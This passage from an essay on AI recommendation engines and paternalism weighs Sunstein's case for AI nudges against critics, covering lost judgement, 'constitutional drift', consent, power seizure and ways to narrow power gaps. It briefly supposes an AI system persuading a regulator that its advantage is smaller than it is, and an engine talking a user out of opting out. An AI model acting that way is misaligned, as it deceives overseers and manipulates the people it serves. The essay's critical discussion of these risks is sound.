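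Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay on that paper, says it can't. Sunstein reads the philosopher John Stuart Mill as arguing that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. On that reading, the argument weakens once an AI system knows those circumstances better than they do. But Mill also thought that people develop judgement by using it, as they develop muscles. Someone who accepts an engine's recommendations for ten years may still have every option she started with but be much worse at choosing among them.

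Another danger is what the essay calls "constitutional drift", in which the engine gradually takes over setting a person's priorities. Sunstein's engines correct for bias, so somebody must decide whether a wish to spend money now is a bias or a reasonable preference. In an example from his 2024 paper, an engine could offer a simple version or a very detailed one, and set the default to whichever the AI system predicts the person would choose if she were informed and unbiased. This is hypothetical consent again, with the AI system judging what she would choose. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein says that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", which is a good test until the nudges begin to change how people judge.

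The evidence that people lose their judgement in this way is still thin. Cosmos Institute cites research in which high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice assignments but 17% worse on exams without it. That suggests people may fail to learn a skill when a machine does the work, but it doesn't show that they stop knowing what they value. People also defer to doctors and mechanics for decades and still think for themselves. The essay is most convincing about someone who delegates nearly every important decision, and about what could happen to her if the engine's owner changed. She would be so used to deferring to the engine that she would be badly prepared to notice if it became dishonest.

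Sunstein disputes the demand that people do their own choosing. According to the University of Oxford's *Second-order agency*, the abstract of one of his talks, people may reasonably delegate decisions when choosing is a burden, and institutions that override this wish are themselves being paternalistic. The teacher, for example, might prefer to spend her time on something other than comparing bonds. His argument therefore gives much stronger support to an engine she has chosen to rely on than to one somebody else has chosen for her.

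The opt-out gives her little protection if the engine can talk her out of using it, as with the teacher's right to withdraw, so it can't make up for a missing choice at the start. An honest engine can steer her without violating her freedom if she asked for the help, keeps some say over what counts as better, and could realistically stop. Guardianship on those terms needs her consent when she delegates and again when she renews.

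A guardian could instead rule without asking for consent, as Wikler's argument about an enhanced majority would allow. Goldstein and Salib use invented numbers to compare seizing power with keeping markets and democracy. A small group with good morals might seize power and achieve half of the best possible future, but with only a 20% chance of success. Keeping markets and democracy achieves 45% of it for certain. If a failed seizure achieves nothing, the expected result of trying is 10%, and the chance of success would have to exceed 90% to make the attempt worthwhile. The comparison leaves out any wrong the group would do by seizing power.

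Goldstein and Salib also draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that some information about what people want may not exist until they face real options and choose. A guardian that chose for everybody would stop getting the evidence it needed. It could let people choose freely in trials, but it would then be relying on their choices again.

### A smaller gap

Kumar suggests that reducing the difference in power may be the only true solution. Reducing it makes the stronger side less able to get around any rule and depends less on anyone's goodwill. The other rules restrict what the stronger side may do but leave its power unchanged.

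Governments could narrow the gap by breaking up dominant firms, or by giving every citizen an AI adviser as capable as the ones that firms use. People might also enhance their own minds. Each method has limits. A person with such an adviser would still depend on a system that can predict her far better than she can predict it. Making all AI systems worse at understanding people would reduce their power to manipulate, but it would also make them worse at explaining a drug trial or noticing that someone hasn't understood a contract.

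A limit on power also requires a way to measure it, and persuasive ability is hard to measure from outside. A firm could withhold its best methods from a regulator's tests and save them for its clients, or its system could persuade the regulator that its advantage over people was smaller than it was. Computing power and market share are easier to measure, but a small system with access to two years of someone's messages might influence her more than a large one with no information about her.

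Consent would still be necessary between parties of equal power. Neighbours of the same strength still need permission to enter each other's houses. But permission is better evidence of what someone wants when power is equal, because neither side can reliably control the other's answer.

Reducing an existing lead may require taking someone's property. The paperclip sect in Carlsmith's story became dominant through lawful sales, so its neighbours would need either its agreement or a good argument for taxing it. Setting a limit before anyone reached it would avoid much of this difficulty, because later buyers would know the terms when they acquired property. An early limit would also be more likely to succeed. The United States could break up Standard Oil because the company, despite its power over the oil market, could not control what judges and voters thought about it.
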